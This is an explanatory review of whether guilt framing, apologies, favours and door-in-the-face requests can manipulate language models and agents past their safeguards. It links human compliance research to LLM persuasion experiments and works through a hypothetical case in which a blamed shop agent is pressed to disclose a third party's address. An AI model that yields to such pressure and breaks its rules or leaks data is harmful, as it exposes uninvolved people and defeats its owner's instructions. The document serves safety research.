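# Guilt and contrition as a way to manipulate language models past their safeguards

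## How guilt could be used against a model's safeguards

Guilt framing means telling a language model that it has done wrong or caused harm, so that the next request looks like a way to make amends. Psychologists have found in experiments that people who feel guilty comply more readily with requests. Language models learn from a very large body of human writing, which is full of people who wrong each other, apologise and try to make up for it, and the chat assistants built on these models apologise readily. Blame might therefore move a model past its safeguards, which are the trained refusals, filters and permissions that developers use to stop it from giving harmful content or taking unauthorised actions.

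"Guilt" here refers to behaviour, meaning what a user writes, what the model writes back and what the model then does. "Contrition" refers to the model's own apologetic output, including admissions of fault, apologies and offers of repair. Neither term implies a feeling. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems with access to email and files, similarly uses words like "believed" and "refused" to describe a system's observable behaviour and its reports about itself. The practical question is whether the text of a model's apology changes what comes after it in the conversation.

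### How an assistant learns to help and to refuse

Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a huge collection of documents. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers then refine it in post-training, which increasingly drives improvements in what models can do, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) names the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same message, and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. Developers can use both methods to teach a model to help and to refuse, so refusal is a learned tendency, much like helpfulness, and the two can conflict.

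Some developers also write down what they are training towards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one such document. It contains hard rules, which no user or outside developer can override, and a larger set of defaults, which they can. A chain of command settles conflicts between instructions by ranking them according to whether they come from OpenAI, the developers who build products on the model, or the users. A hard rule forbids helping someone with a bomb. Avoiding abuse is only a default, so a user who asks the model to mock them should generally get what they asked for. Because rank depends on where an instruction comes from, a user whom the model has wronged has no more authority than any other user.

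OpenAI concedes that its models do not fully behave as intended, partly because training cannot cover every situation and partly because a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. A model that refuses a request made on its own may comply when the same request comes at the end of a long quarrel.

Developers therefore add layers outside the model. Giarrusso and colleagues describe classifiers and specialised models that detect and block malicious activity, but they note that many of these filters sort messages by the kind of harm in the content and do little to detect how a conversation is steering the model. When someone spreads an attempt over several messages, the early ones, such as a complaint about bad service, contain nothing harmful for such a filter to detect.

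### Why agents raise the stakes

A chatbot that gives in to guilt produces text it should have withheld. An agent that does so may delete a file or send an email, because it is a language model with tools, memory and permission to act. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging channels, stored memory, scheduled tasks and a computer's command line. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change or revoke its permissions. Anyone else who could send it messages was a non-owner.

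A boundary-crossing request is one that the model should decline under its rules or its owner's instructions. With an agent, the wording of such a request may be innocent. An owner can tell the agent to "delete that folder", for example, but a stranger can't. A filter for dangerous content won't distinguish between the two requests, so the agent has to keep track of who is asking and what that person may ask for.

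*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that models running as agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots. The claim rests on earlier studies, at least one of them from 2024, so the size of the gap in current models is uncertain. Even so, a model's safe behavior in a chat window is weak evidence that it will behave safely with access to a customer database.

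### From accusation to repair

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent. The agent can look up orders and refund postage, and the shop has told it to disclose an address to nobody except the account holder. A parcel arrives four days late, after the birthday it was for. The supposed chain then has four steps:

1. The customer accuses the agent of promising delivery by Friday and spoiling the birthday.
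2. The agent admits that it gave the wrong date, and apologises.
3. The agent looks for a repair. It offers to refund the postage, the customer replies that money will not bring the day back, and the agent asks what would help.
4. The customer says that the parcel spent those four days with another of the shop's customers, and that the least the agent can do is to pass on that person's address.

Up to the third step, this is decent customer service. The customer asks for something the agent must decline only in the last step, and does so through a repair request, which presents the thing requested as the way to make up for a wrong. The late parcel may well entitle the customer to an apology and a refund of the postage, but not to the address of a third person who had no part in the delay. The agent must still refuse any request it would have had to refuse if the parcel had arrived on time.

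This sequence is a hypothesis, and it can fail at any step. The agent may dispute the date, or stop after apologising or offering the refund. It may also give the address to anybody who asks, in which case the accusation and the apology had no effect, and the shop's problem is that its agent doesn't protect addresses.

### Four versions of the wrong

In the parcel story, the agent actually gave the wrong date. A real fault is the hardest version of guilt manipulation to deal with, because the agent should admit the fault and, in fairness, offer some kind of repair. It still has to judge how much repair is due and whether it has the authority to grant it. Shapira and colleagues tried this version on a live agent that had named people in a public post without their consent.

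The customer might instead be lying, and the agent never mentioned Friday. Apologizing would then be a mistake, but a likely one because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or its rules. The agent cannot always check the accusation. As OpenAI notes, a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and a customer can blame it for something in a conversation it has no record of. The agent could look up the promise only if it had access to the shop's message log.

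Sometimes the user presents the refusal itself as the harm. The customer asks for the address outright, the agent declines, and the customer writes that being turned away like this is what hurts. The agent then has no other way to make amends, since only compliance undoes a refusal. Such protests are hard to handle because some of them are right. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and says a model violates its rules if it responds with ethical questions instead of the plan. A model that treated every objection to a refusal as manipulation would fail users with fair complaints like this one.

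Last, the user can be the one who apologises. The customer says sorry for having shouted and expects the agent to soften in return. The pressure comes from reciprocity, the norm that one returns a favour or a concession, since nobody has accused the model of anything. This case is at the edge of the subject, but it belongs here because an experimenter who groups the user's apologies with the model's will not know which had an effect.

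### Guilt among other kinds of pressure

The same customer could instead flatter the agent by calling it the only competent member of staff, threaten it with a savage review, create urgency by saying that the courier leaves in ten minutes, or claim authority by saying they are the shop's regional manager. None of these tactics depends on anything the agent has done, whereas guilt framing refers to a past wrong and presents compliance as a way to make up for it.

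Guilt framing is most similar to an appeal based on distress. A customer who is miserable about the birthday but blames nobody is appealing to sympathy. This becomes guilt framing once the customer adds that the agent caused the misery. Real messages mix these appeals freely, and an accusation often comes with a threat to complain.

Researchers' categories do not always separate guilt from similar tactics. Giarrusso and colleagues sorted jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards forbid, into seven families. They refined the scheme on 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, in which 48 master's students attacked a seven-billion-parameter model called Minerva. The persuasion family has separate categories for claimed authority, urgency and coercion, but it groups emotional appeals with praise, references to past cooperation and suggestions that the model owes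 the user something. Appeals to guilt would mostly belong in that combined category, though an accusation that dwells on bad consequences could equally count as coercion. A success rate for the whole category is therefore weak evidence of how well guilt in particular works.

The same caution applies to explanations. *PrompTrend* (2025), a study of attack prompts, attributes the success of emotional framings to a conflict in training: models optimised for helpfulness struggle to tell a genuine emotional context from a manipulative one. This is plausible because, as in the parcel story, honest and dishonest complaints can match word for word until the final request. But it is an interpretation of success rates, which cannot by themselves show why a model complied.

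### What social engineers do with people

Security specialists have worried for decades about this sort of pressure on human staff. They call it social engineering, which means using deceit or pressure to get people to break security rules. *Necessity for Ethics in Social Engineering Research* (Mouton, Malan and colleagues, 2015) lists reciprocation and moral duty among the most common psychological vulnerabilities that attackers exploit.

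In *People Hacking*, a 1997 talk to a hacker audience, a speaker called Harl gave an early list of three features of a situation that make a target more likely to comply: shared responsibility, a chance to get into someone's good books, and moral duty. Harl put guilt under moral duty, reasoning that people will avoid feeling guilty if they can. A few years later, Stevens's *Enhancing Defenses Against Social Engineering* expanded the list and separated guilt from moral duty. In Stevens's version, moral duty applies when the target believes "that there is a wrong that compliance will mitigate", while guilt applies when the target expects to feel bad about refusing, for instance because a refusal would land the person asking in serious trouble.

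For Stevens, guilt is what the target would feel after saying no, so it resembles the version in which the refusal is the harm. Repairing a past wrong comes under moral duty instead, and the wrong need not be the target's own. Neither author describes the full sequence of accusation, apology and repair, and Stevens was working from Harl, so the two lists are not independent evidence. Both are practical advice from people who knew the trade, and neither contains measurements.

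Indebtedness is better established in the literature. *Internet-Based Social Engineering Psychology, Attacks, and Defenses* (Longtchi, Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 244 papers and identifies 46 psychological factors that online attackers exploit, including reciprocity. According to the survey, people often feel indebted to someone who has helped them, even when the favour that person wants back is of a different size. An attacker can therefore do a small favour and ask for a larger one in return. The survey found that attackers exploit authority more than any other factor.

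Guilt is not among the 46 factors, six of which are emotional: greed, fear, sympathy, empathy, loneliness and hopelessness. One likely reason is that Longtchi and colleagues reviewed attacks through email, websites and social networks, where the attacker is often a stranger, and it is hard to blame a stranger for something. Guilt needs a shared history, which a conversation with an assistant creates within a few messages. The assistant may also make a mistake during the conversation that the attacker can blame it for.

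Harl had doubts about persuasion by text, remarking that it is very easy to refuse someone over typed chat, where the target can neither see nor hear the person asking. Much of what makes a human clerk give in is absent from a model's situation, such as the raised voice, the queue behind the customer, and the wish for an unpleasant feeling to stop. The pattern in the writing could still carry over, since an apology tends to lead to an offer and an offer to a concession. The human classifications are useful for suggesting what to test on a model, but they can't replace the test.

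### Two questions to keep apart

Does blame raise compliance? And if it does, is the model's apology doing the work?

In an invented example, the shop's agent gives out the address to 4 in every 100 people who simply ask for it. That share is the compliance rate, and it also serves as the direct baseline because nothing came before the request. The agent gives the address to 12 in every 100 people who blame it first. This rise of eight percentage points would not prove that guilt works, because a long exchange about a late parcel also makes a question about an address sound like ordinary delivery business. To rule out this other explanation, an experimenter needs a matched control, which here is a conversation about the same parcel, of the same length and in the same tone, without the accusation.

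Even a clean result on the effect of blame would not show whether the apology matters, because nearly every agent that a customer blames also apologises. To separate the two, the experimenter would have to keep the accusation the same and vary the reply, so that the agent apologises in some conversations and in others records the delay and moves on. If apologising makes the agent more likely to give away the address later, training models to acknowledge faults in plainer terms might protect it. If the accusation alone has that effect, the same training would make the agent curter but no less likely to give the address away.

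## What guilt does to compliance in people

Psychologists have studied guilt and compliance in two ways, with different results. In transgression experiments, researchers get people to do harm, or to think they have, and then test whether they are more willing to help. Studies of guilt appeals use messages meant to make readers feel guilty and offer them something to do about it, as charity advertisements often do. A customer who blames a shop's agent for a late parcel falls between the two. The agent may have made the mistake, as in a transgression experiment, but the customer brings it up to get something, as in an appeal.

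### Experiments on people who had done harm

Later reviews often cite three papers from 1967 to 1972. In one of them, Freedman, Wallington and Bless (1967) reported three experiments. Chilenski (1978), *Ameliorative helping and the transgression-compliance phenomenon*, a master's thesis that reviews about twenty studies of this kind, describes their designs. In one experiment, participants lied to the experimenter, denying that they knew about a test. In the other two, they spilled a set of file cards and made it unusable. The experimenters then asked for volunteers for further experiments. Freedman and colleagues reasoned that a guilty person can treat an unpleasant favour as "his good deed for the day", which makes up for the bad one. Guilt should therefore raise compliance with many kinds of request, including requests unrelated to the harm.

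Carlsmith and Gross (1969) had participants play a teacher who gives a learner electric shocks. Participants were then asked to make telephone calls for an unrelated campaign to save redwood trees.

Regan, Williams and Sparling (1972) tested the idea in a shopping centre. A man asked women to take his photograph, and some of them came away thinking they had broken his camera. Each woman then met a second accomplice, whose bag was open. Graton and Mailliez (2019) recount in *A Theory of Guilt Appeals* that the women who thought they had broken the camera were more likely to tell this stranger about the bag. The stranger had nothing to do with the camera and did not ask for help, so the experiment shows a rise in spontaneous helpfulness, which is not quite the same as compliance.

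Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have estimated how strongly transgression correlates with compliance. O'Keefe's *Guilt and Social Influence* (2000) found an average correlation of 0.28, according to *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023). *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (Boster, Cruz and colleagues, 2016) found 0.26 across 47 results. A correlation of 0.28 would arise if, for example, 64% of the people who had done harm agreed to a request and 36% of the others did. That is a substantial effect by the standards of social psychology. The 2016 review also found no sign that the effect varied with the kind of study. After a correction for imperfect measurement, which raised the estimate to 0.35, no variation between results was left for other factors to explain.

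A more recent attempt did not reproduce the effect. In *Guilt, Shame, Sympathy, and Prosocial Behavior*, Dempsey and Mann (2017) warned students that the laboratory's computers were old and that pressing the keys too quickly might overload them. Some students' computers then appeared to crash for good. Afterwards an assistant mentioned that a professor would appreciate help with another questionnaire. Of the 46 students who had "broken" a computer while alone, 48% helped, compared with 32% of the 41 whose computer had worked. The difference was not statistically significant, but with groups this small the true difference could be anything from slightly below zero to about 36 percentage points, so the result is compatible with both the older findings and no effect.

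The students barely felt guilty. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who had broken the computer rated their guilt at 1.74 and the others at 1.59. The assistant also reprimanded some of them, asking what they had pressed and hoping aloud that the professor had backed up everyone's data. The reprimand is about as close as the transgression experiments come to the accusation in the parcel story, but it made almost no difference. Of the reprimanded students, 50% helped, compared with 46% of those told not to worry.

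### Whether guilt is what makes them comply

Chilenski objected that researchers in the original experiments had assumed guilt without checking for it. Participants who gave shocks had a good excuse because they were following a scientist's instructions, and so did many of the others, who had an accident that the experimenter had made unavoidable. In the few studies that asked participants how they felt, Chilenski found little support for guilt as the explanation. Only five studies included what Chilenski considered the best test, a request to help someone other than the victim, and in one of those the transgressors helped no more than the control group.

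Chilenski then ran an experiment that separately varied how responsible participants felt for the harm and whether their help would undo it. People helped more when their help would undo the harm, but how responsible or guilty they felt made no difference. Other results also cast doubt on guilt as the explanation. Dempsey and Mann cite work from the early 1970s in which sympathy for the victim raised helping as much as guilt did.

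The evidence that people help more after doing harm is much firmer than the evidence for the usual explanation, that guilt hurts and helping relieves it. If a situation with a victim and an available remedy is enough to prompt help, a language model could have learned the same pattern from human writing. If people helped only to relieve guilt, there would be little reason to expect the same of a model, which may feel nothing.

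### Messages that try to make people feel guilty

Guilt appeals are weaker. Peng and colleagues pooled 26 studies, with 7,512 participants in total, that compared a guilt appeal with an emotionally neutral control. The average effect was g = 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28).

Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals differ, with a small correction for studies with few participants. A g of 0.19 means that the two groups overlap almost completely. Someone picked at random from those who saw the appeal would score higher than someone picked from the control group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the appeal had no effect. If 20% of people normally agree to a request, and willingness to agree follows a bell curve, an effect of this size would raise that to about 26%. The transgression effect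 of 0.28 is on a different scale, and when converted to Hedges' g it would raise 20% to about 40%.

Persuading six more people in every hundred is useful to a charity that writes to a million households, but of little use to a fraudster who has one clerk to persuade. Someone who can send a model thousands of messages at almost no cost is in a position more like the charity's.

The effects also vary widely around the average. Peng and colleagues estimated that 91% of the spread in their results reflected real differences between effects rather than chance. The standard deviation of the true effects was about 0.49, more than twice the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, roughly a third are below zero, meaning that those guilt appeals push people away from what they ask for.

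Some of the spread comes from what researchers measured. The appeals raised reported guilt by 0.46 and intentions to act by 0.29, but actual behaviour by only 0.16. Most studies measured the effect straight away, and the only one that waited more than a week found an effect of about zero. Published studies averaged 0.22 and the four unpublished ones 0.01, which gives some reason to suspect publication bias, although the standard tests did not detect it.

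Xu and Guo's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Guilt on Health-Related Attitudes and Intentions* (2018) reports a much higher figure, a correlation of 0.49. Peng and colleagues object that some of the included studies manipulated things other than guilt, such as beliefs about what other people do. The meta-analysis also covers only attitudes and intentions, which are easier to shift than behaviour.

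Guilt appeals may do so much less than transgressions because the reader can see someone trying to produce the feeling and can guess why. In the camera experiment, the woman reached her own conclusion about what she had done, and nobody afterwards connected it with the bag. George Washington University's *What's the Effect of Guilt Appeal?* describes research by Monique Turner's team in which the sender's apparent motive changed how well guilt worked. The team advised companies selling something to avoid strong guilt appeals and perhaps guilt altogether. Social campaigns could be less careful, although strong appeals made people angry in both cases.

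### What makes an appeal stronger or weaker

Peng and colleagues also compared different kinds of appeal. Their averages are below, on the same scale as the overall figure of 0.19.

| Feature of the appeal | Average effect with it | Average effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Blames the reader for the harm | 0.08 (12 studies) | 0.36 (14 studies) |
| Presents the cause as within the reader's control | 0.18 (18 studies) | 0.22 (8 studies) |
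| Traces the harm to something changeable, such as a habit | 0.23 (16 studies) | 0.09 (10 studies) |
| Suggests a way to repair the harm | 0.22 (23 studies) | −0.20 (3 studies) |

Peng and colleagues report all four differences as statistically significant when tested one at a time. Those results are weak evidence, because the same test also gave a significant difference between online, university and community samples, whose averages were 0.19, 0.19 and 0.20. A second analysis, which put the features into one model, is more informative. In that model, blaming the reader probably lowered the effect; the estimated drop was 0.28, with an interval for the change from −0.60 to 0.04. The paper still reports control as significant in this analysis, but its interval runs from −2.54 to 2.24, so the result doesn't show whether control raises or lowers the effect. The other two features were not significant.

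Responsibility is therefore the moderator to take seriously. Telling people they had caused harm worked less well than only describing the suffering, which is surprising because theories of guilt generally hold that people feel it when they think they caused harm. Peng and colleagues offer two explanations. First, people can feel a general duty towards others without having wronged them, and a description of suffering lets them recognise that duty for themselves. Second, people who are told "you did this" can deny that they caused the harm, that they meant it, or that they could have prevented it. In Scientific American's *Guilt-Tripping for the Public Good Often Achieves Its Intended Result*, the persuasion scholar Robin Nabi recommends saying that "we" need to do something different, so that the listener is no longer the bad guy.

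Closeness to the victim made no clear difference. Appeals about someone with a personal tie to the reader averaged 0.20, those about strangers 0.15, and those about animals, nature and other non-human victims 0.27, but these gaps are small and uncertain. Appeals in text alone averaged 0.32 and those with text and pictures 0.18, again with wide uncertainty. These results do not support Harl's view that a typed plea is easy to refuse.

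### Why an explicit demand can backfire

The evidence on repair seems to conflict. Appeals that suggested a remedy did better in the meta-analysis, though only three studies tested appeals that suggested none. Graton, Ric and Gonzalez (2016) found that suggesting a remedy can also backfire. They had French participants recall something they felt guilty about, then measured their willingness to act for the environment. *The Relationship Between Guilt and Prosocial Behavior* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2018) lists the experiment as a null result because guilt by itself did not predict willingness. But according to Graton and Mailliez, guilty participants were more helpful when the message hinted at a way to make amends, and went against the message when it spelled the remedy out too bluntly.

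Psychologists call this second response reactance. People who feel that someone is taking away their freedom to choose try to restore it, sometimes by doing the opposite of what that person wants. A guilty person is already looking for a way to make amends, and a hint lets them see the act as their own decision, while a demand makes it feel like giving in.

Graton and Mailliez also suggest that a blunt message may overload guilty people's attention, so that they reject it. In earlier work, Graton and Ric found that guilt draws people's attention to anything connected with repair. This would explain why a demand could work less well on guilty people than on others, but the direct evidence is thin, since the attention study involved neither persuasive messages nor any real means of repair.

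Resentment at the pressure may explain why blunt guilt appeals fail better than the amount of guilt they produce does. An older explanation is that moderate guilt persuades people and strong guilt puts them off. O'Keefe's review gave this some support, finding across five studies that more explicit appeals were less persuasive, with a correlation of −0.26. Turner and Rains's *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021) tested the idea on 26 studies and found no relation, linear or curved, between the amount of guilt and the change in attitudes or intentions. Stronger appeals did produce more guilt, but they also produced anger, with a correlation of 0.24.

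### What guilty people will do, and for whom

In most of these experiments the request was for something good, such as volunteering or saving trees, whereas an attacker who blames a model wants it to do something wrong. *Effects of positive and negative requests on compliance following transgression* (McMillen, Jackson and Austin, 1974) compared the two kinds of request. The researchers induced half of 50 female students to cheat on a test, then asked every student to circulate a petition, either for a socially desirable cause or for one that was not. Cheating raised compliance only when the cause was desirable. The researchers proposed that people comply after a transgression to restore their good opinion of themselves, and that a disreputable favour does not help with that.

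The study found no effect for the undesirable petition, but this proves little because each group had only about a dozen students. The result is, however, consistent with a far larger body of work. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) pooled 132 results from 14,443 participants who had done, recalled or imagined something bad. Afterwards they did more good than a control group, with an effect of 0.27, but there was no reliable sign that they did more harm.

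This is mildly reassuring about people, but only if they recognise that the second act is wrong. A repair request makes that harder because it describes the forbidden act as a kindness.

People sometimes make amends at a third person's expense, as the agent in the parcel story would by giving out the address. De Hooge and colleagues (2011) made some participants feel guilty towards one person, then asked participants to divide money for a birthday gift among that person and several others. The guilty participants gave that person more and the others less. By the usual standards of this research they were being helpful, since they made amends to the person they had wronged, but they did so with money that would otherwise have gone to people who had done nothing to deserve the loss.

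Guilt seems to make people help mainly the victim. Tang and colleagues' meta-analysis of Chinese and Western research found that inducing guilt had a small effect on helpful behaviour overall and a larger one when the victim benefited. In five experiments by Cryder and colleagues, guilt led people to make amends only if the victim was there to see it. But the women with the camera helped a stranger, and two experiments by Ketelaar and Au also point the other way. In one of them, guilt about something unrelated made people more cooperative in a game, though only those who were otherwise inclined to be selfish. Guilt can therefore lead people to help others too, but a request on behalf of the victim is more likely to succeed.

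### When an AI system makes the appeal

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study of persuasion by an AI model, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some discussed a question about public policy, investment or health with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. Others read cards that favoured one side. In one version of the chat, the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt.

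The researchers used a second model to look for those tactics in the policy conversations and found them in 30.3% of the persuader's responses when it was told to manipulate and 8.8% when it was not. Both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, but the manipulative version did not do significantly better than the other. Because people were randomly assigned to a version, this is fairly good evidence that manipulation made the model little more persuasive on these topics, though the result covers all the tactics together.

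The evidence on guilt in particular is only correlational. People were less likely to change their beliefs or act in the direction the model wanted in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so in conversations where it disparaged some other group. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these results for multiple comparisons, and the model may have appealed to guilt because the person had already begun to resist. Still, the result for guilt and fear is consistent with the earlier finding that people tend to push back when they notice someone trying to make them feel guilty.

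### Predictions for models

If language models have picked up the human pattern, experiments with a matched control should show the following.

1. Blaming a model for a real mistake should make it readier to grant ordinary favours. For a favour it grants 20% of the time, the transgression experiments suggest a rise to about 40%, and the research on guilt appeals a rise to about 26%. If a large test finds no rise at all, the human effect does not carry over.

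2. Blame should do little for a request that is plainly harmful, such as one for help with a weapon. If compliance rises as much there as it does for ordinary favours, models lack a limit that people appear to have.

3. Blame should do more when the request looks like a kindness to the user and somebody else bears the cost, as with the address in the parcel story. The user who suffered the harm should also get further than another user who makes the same request. If both do equally well, the model has become more compliant in general and is not trying to repair anything.

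4. A plain account of the harm should work at least as well as an accusation, because appeals that blamed people did worse than those that did not. A model that gives way more to the accusation is responding to blame in a way that people, on average, do not.

5. The effect should shrink if the user says that a different system made the mistake. If it stays the same size, sympathy for the user is enough to explain it and the model's own fault is irrelevant.

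6. Hinting at a remedy should get better results than demanding one. This prediction looks the likeliest to fail. Developers train models to follow explicit instructions, and a model may have nothing that corresponds to a person's dislike of pressure. In that case a blunt demand, which often defeats itself with people, could be the more effective form.

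## Favours and concessions: tests on people and on models

Reciprocity, like guilt, makes a request look like a way to settle a debt, but a person can owe the debt without having done anything wrong. The customer who apologised for shouting at the shop's agent was relying on reciprocity. Two large experiments have tested versions of it on language models, one with favours among other tactics and one with concessions.

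### What people do after a favour

The sociologist Alvin Gouldner argued in 1960 that a universal norm requires people to help those who have helped them. *The Path from Favors to Compliance* (Goei, 2003) reviews the usual account, in which someone who has received a favour feels obliged to return it, finds that feeling unpleasant, and tries to relieve it by agreeing to a request.

In the best-known experiment, from 1971, Regan had an accomplice bring some participants a soft drink they had not asked for, then ask every participant to buy raffle tickets. Those who had received a drink bought about twice as many tickets as those who had not. Regan measured how much participants liked the accomplice, but not how obliged they felt, and inferred that obligation caused any effect of the drink that liking couldn't explain. Goei objects that gratitude or a good mood would explain that effect just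 as well.

Goei's own experiments were designed to separate obligation ("I have to") from gratitude ("I want to"). In the pretest, an accomplice brought the participant a soft drink, then either said there was no need to return the favour or said that the participant now owed one. Obligation and gratitude proved distinct, and the main experiment supported gratitude as the reason people comply. As with guilt in Chilenski's review, the behaviour is better established than the feeling behind it. If gratitude is the reason, favours resemble guilt less than the usual account suggests, because a grateful person has no bad feeling to get rid of.

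### Asking for too much first

A requester can also make someone feel obliged by making a concession. Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975), in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, had accomplices stop students on a university campus and ask them to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours. Of the students who heard only this request, 16.7% agreed. Another group first heard a far larger request, to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre every week for two years. After refusing it, 50.0% agreed to the zoo trip. Further control groups showed that this door-in-the-face technique worked only if the students had refused the large request themselves and the same person then made the smaller one.

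In 2021 Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the experiment with 410 people at the University of Cologne. They found almost the same pattern, as Genschow reports in *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

The effect is much smaller across the whole literature than in the zoo experiment. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites meta-analyses with average correlations between about 0.07 and 0.15, and one with an odds ratio of 1.46, compared with 5 in that experiment. The odds are the number of people who agree for each person who refuses, and the odds ratio is the odds with the large request divided by the odds without it. For a favour that 20% of people normally grant, a ratio of 1.46 means a rise to about 27%, almost the same as the estimate for guilt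 appeals.

The technique works better for good causes than for selfish ones, and both requests must come in the same conversation with no delay between them. If someone else makes the second request, the effect can reverse unless the first requester stays in the room. An outrageous first request can leave people less willing to agree to the small one than if they had heard it alone.

### Four explanations for the same effect

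Cialdini and colleagues explained the result by reciprocity: the requester has made a concession, so the other person feels they should make one too. A second explanation is contrast, because two hours at the zoo sounds like very little after two years at a detention centre. Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976) use an example from the comic strip *Blondie* to show why the two are hard to separate. Blondie asks to keep a hat, a dress and a pair of shoes, her husband refuses, and she asks to keep only the hat. Her second request both lowers the price and makes a concession, so either explanation could apply.

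The third explanation is guilt. Someone who turns down a good cause may feel they have let somebody down, and agreeing to the smaller request lets them make up for it. The fourth is social responsibility, the idea that people help because they think they ought to support a worthy cause. Both explanations fit the effect's link with good causes. The need for a personal refusal suggests that contrast alone doesn't explain the effect. Genschow's team interpreted their own analyses as support for reciprocity. According to Jordan, each of the four explanations has partial support, and the dispute remains open after five decades.

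One way to test the guilt explanation is to follow a refused large request with a second request that is not a concession. If guilt makes people more helpful in general, as some transgression experiments suggest, they should be more likely to agree to the second request. In *To comply or not comply* (1975), researchers made a large request, then asked the same people to answer 30 questions for a different organisation. Of these people, 21.9% agreed, compared with 33.3% of those who had received no earlier request and 51.9% of those who had first received a small one. The results fit self-perception theory, which holds that people infer what they are like from their recent behaviour, so someone who has refused once comes to see themselves as a person who refuses.

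This result counts against the idea that refusing leaves people with a general wish to make amends. It is not decisive, because people who feel guilty tend to help the person they wronged, and here the second request came from another organisation. A better test would have the same person make both requests, which is easy to arrange with a language model.

### Favours to a model

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles of persuasion, including reciprocity, from the popular work on influence by Cialdini, a co-author of the paper. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering, about six regulated substances. They chose these substances because the models sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that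 used it and a matched control that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, 126,000 in total.

Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive prompts. It rose for all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and the increase was statistically significant for 19.

| Principle | Matched control | Persuasive version | Difference in percentage points |
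|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment (agreeing to something small first) | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity (shared identity) | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof (others do it) | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity (time is short) | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% | 7 |

Reciprocity, the closest of the seven persuasion principles to guilt, was one of the two weakest. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles by these results, because the effects depended heavily on each prompt's wording. Even compliance with the control prompts, which contain no persuasion, ranged from 19% to 57% depending on wording.

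The published example for reciprocity also helps to explain the small difference. The user gives the model notes in both versions, and only the effort that went into them differs. The seven points therefore measure what a bigger favour adds to a smaller one. If even a small favour sways the model, this comparison misses most of the effect. An experiment on reciprocity as a whole would need a control in which the user gives the model nothing.

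The published control for commitment has a different weakness, because it is the question alone, while the persuasive version has a complete exchange before the question. Commitment accounts for about a third of the average rise across the seven principles, so the overall figure of 16 points partly reflects a comparison between conversations of different lengths.

Grading is a lesser concern. The researchers counted partial answers as compliance, which raises the absolute rates. A language model did the grading, and its scores correlated at about 0.73 with those of human raters, who checked a sample of 70 conversations, according to Dolan's *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (2026). Jordan notes that the grader was GPT-5 mini, one of the three models under test. Grading errors probably affect both versions of a prompt about equally, so they distort the compliance rates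 more than the differences between versions.

An earlier pilot, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger effect. In 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. Reciprocity had a smaller effect there too, raising compliance with requests for an insult from 12% to 23%. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, takes the smaller effect in 2026 as a sign that newer models are harder to persuade. That may be right, but the pilot also used an easier request, since a requested insult harms nobody.

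The newer models sometimes detected what the user was doing. One reasoning trace described the user as trying to butter the model up. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan, without giving figures, that compliance plummets when a model detects a tactic, so they had to use subtler wording. If they are right, these models resemble people who resist blunt guilt appeals, and a user who openly accuses a model may be less successful than one who mentions a favour in passing.

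### Concessions to a model

None of the seven principles involved a real refusal followed by a smaller request. Some attack research had included retreating to a smaller request among its tactics and ranked it near the bottom, but in at least one case the model never refused. Jordan's experiment, with conversations collected in August 2026, was designed to include a real refusal.

Jordan wrote 60 requests with the help of language models. Each asks the model to name the one institution of a certain kind that it considers worst in some respect, for example the advertising agency most complacent about problems it has known about for years. The larger version asks the model to rank every such institution, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagrees a fool or brainwashed. Every conversation ended with the small request, and Jordan varied what came before it:

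- nothing, which gives the direct baseline;
- a harmless factual question about the same kind of institution;
- the larger version of the same request;
- the larger version of a request on a different topic.

Nine models each received all 60 items ten times in each condition. Two other models, neither made by the tested model's developer, graded the answers. An answer counted as compliance only if both graded it that way. The results for the first three conditions were as follows.

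| Model | Direct baseline | After a harmless question | After the larger version | Change from baseline, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
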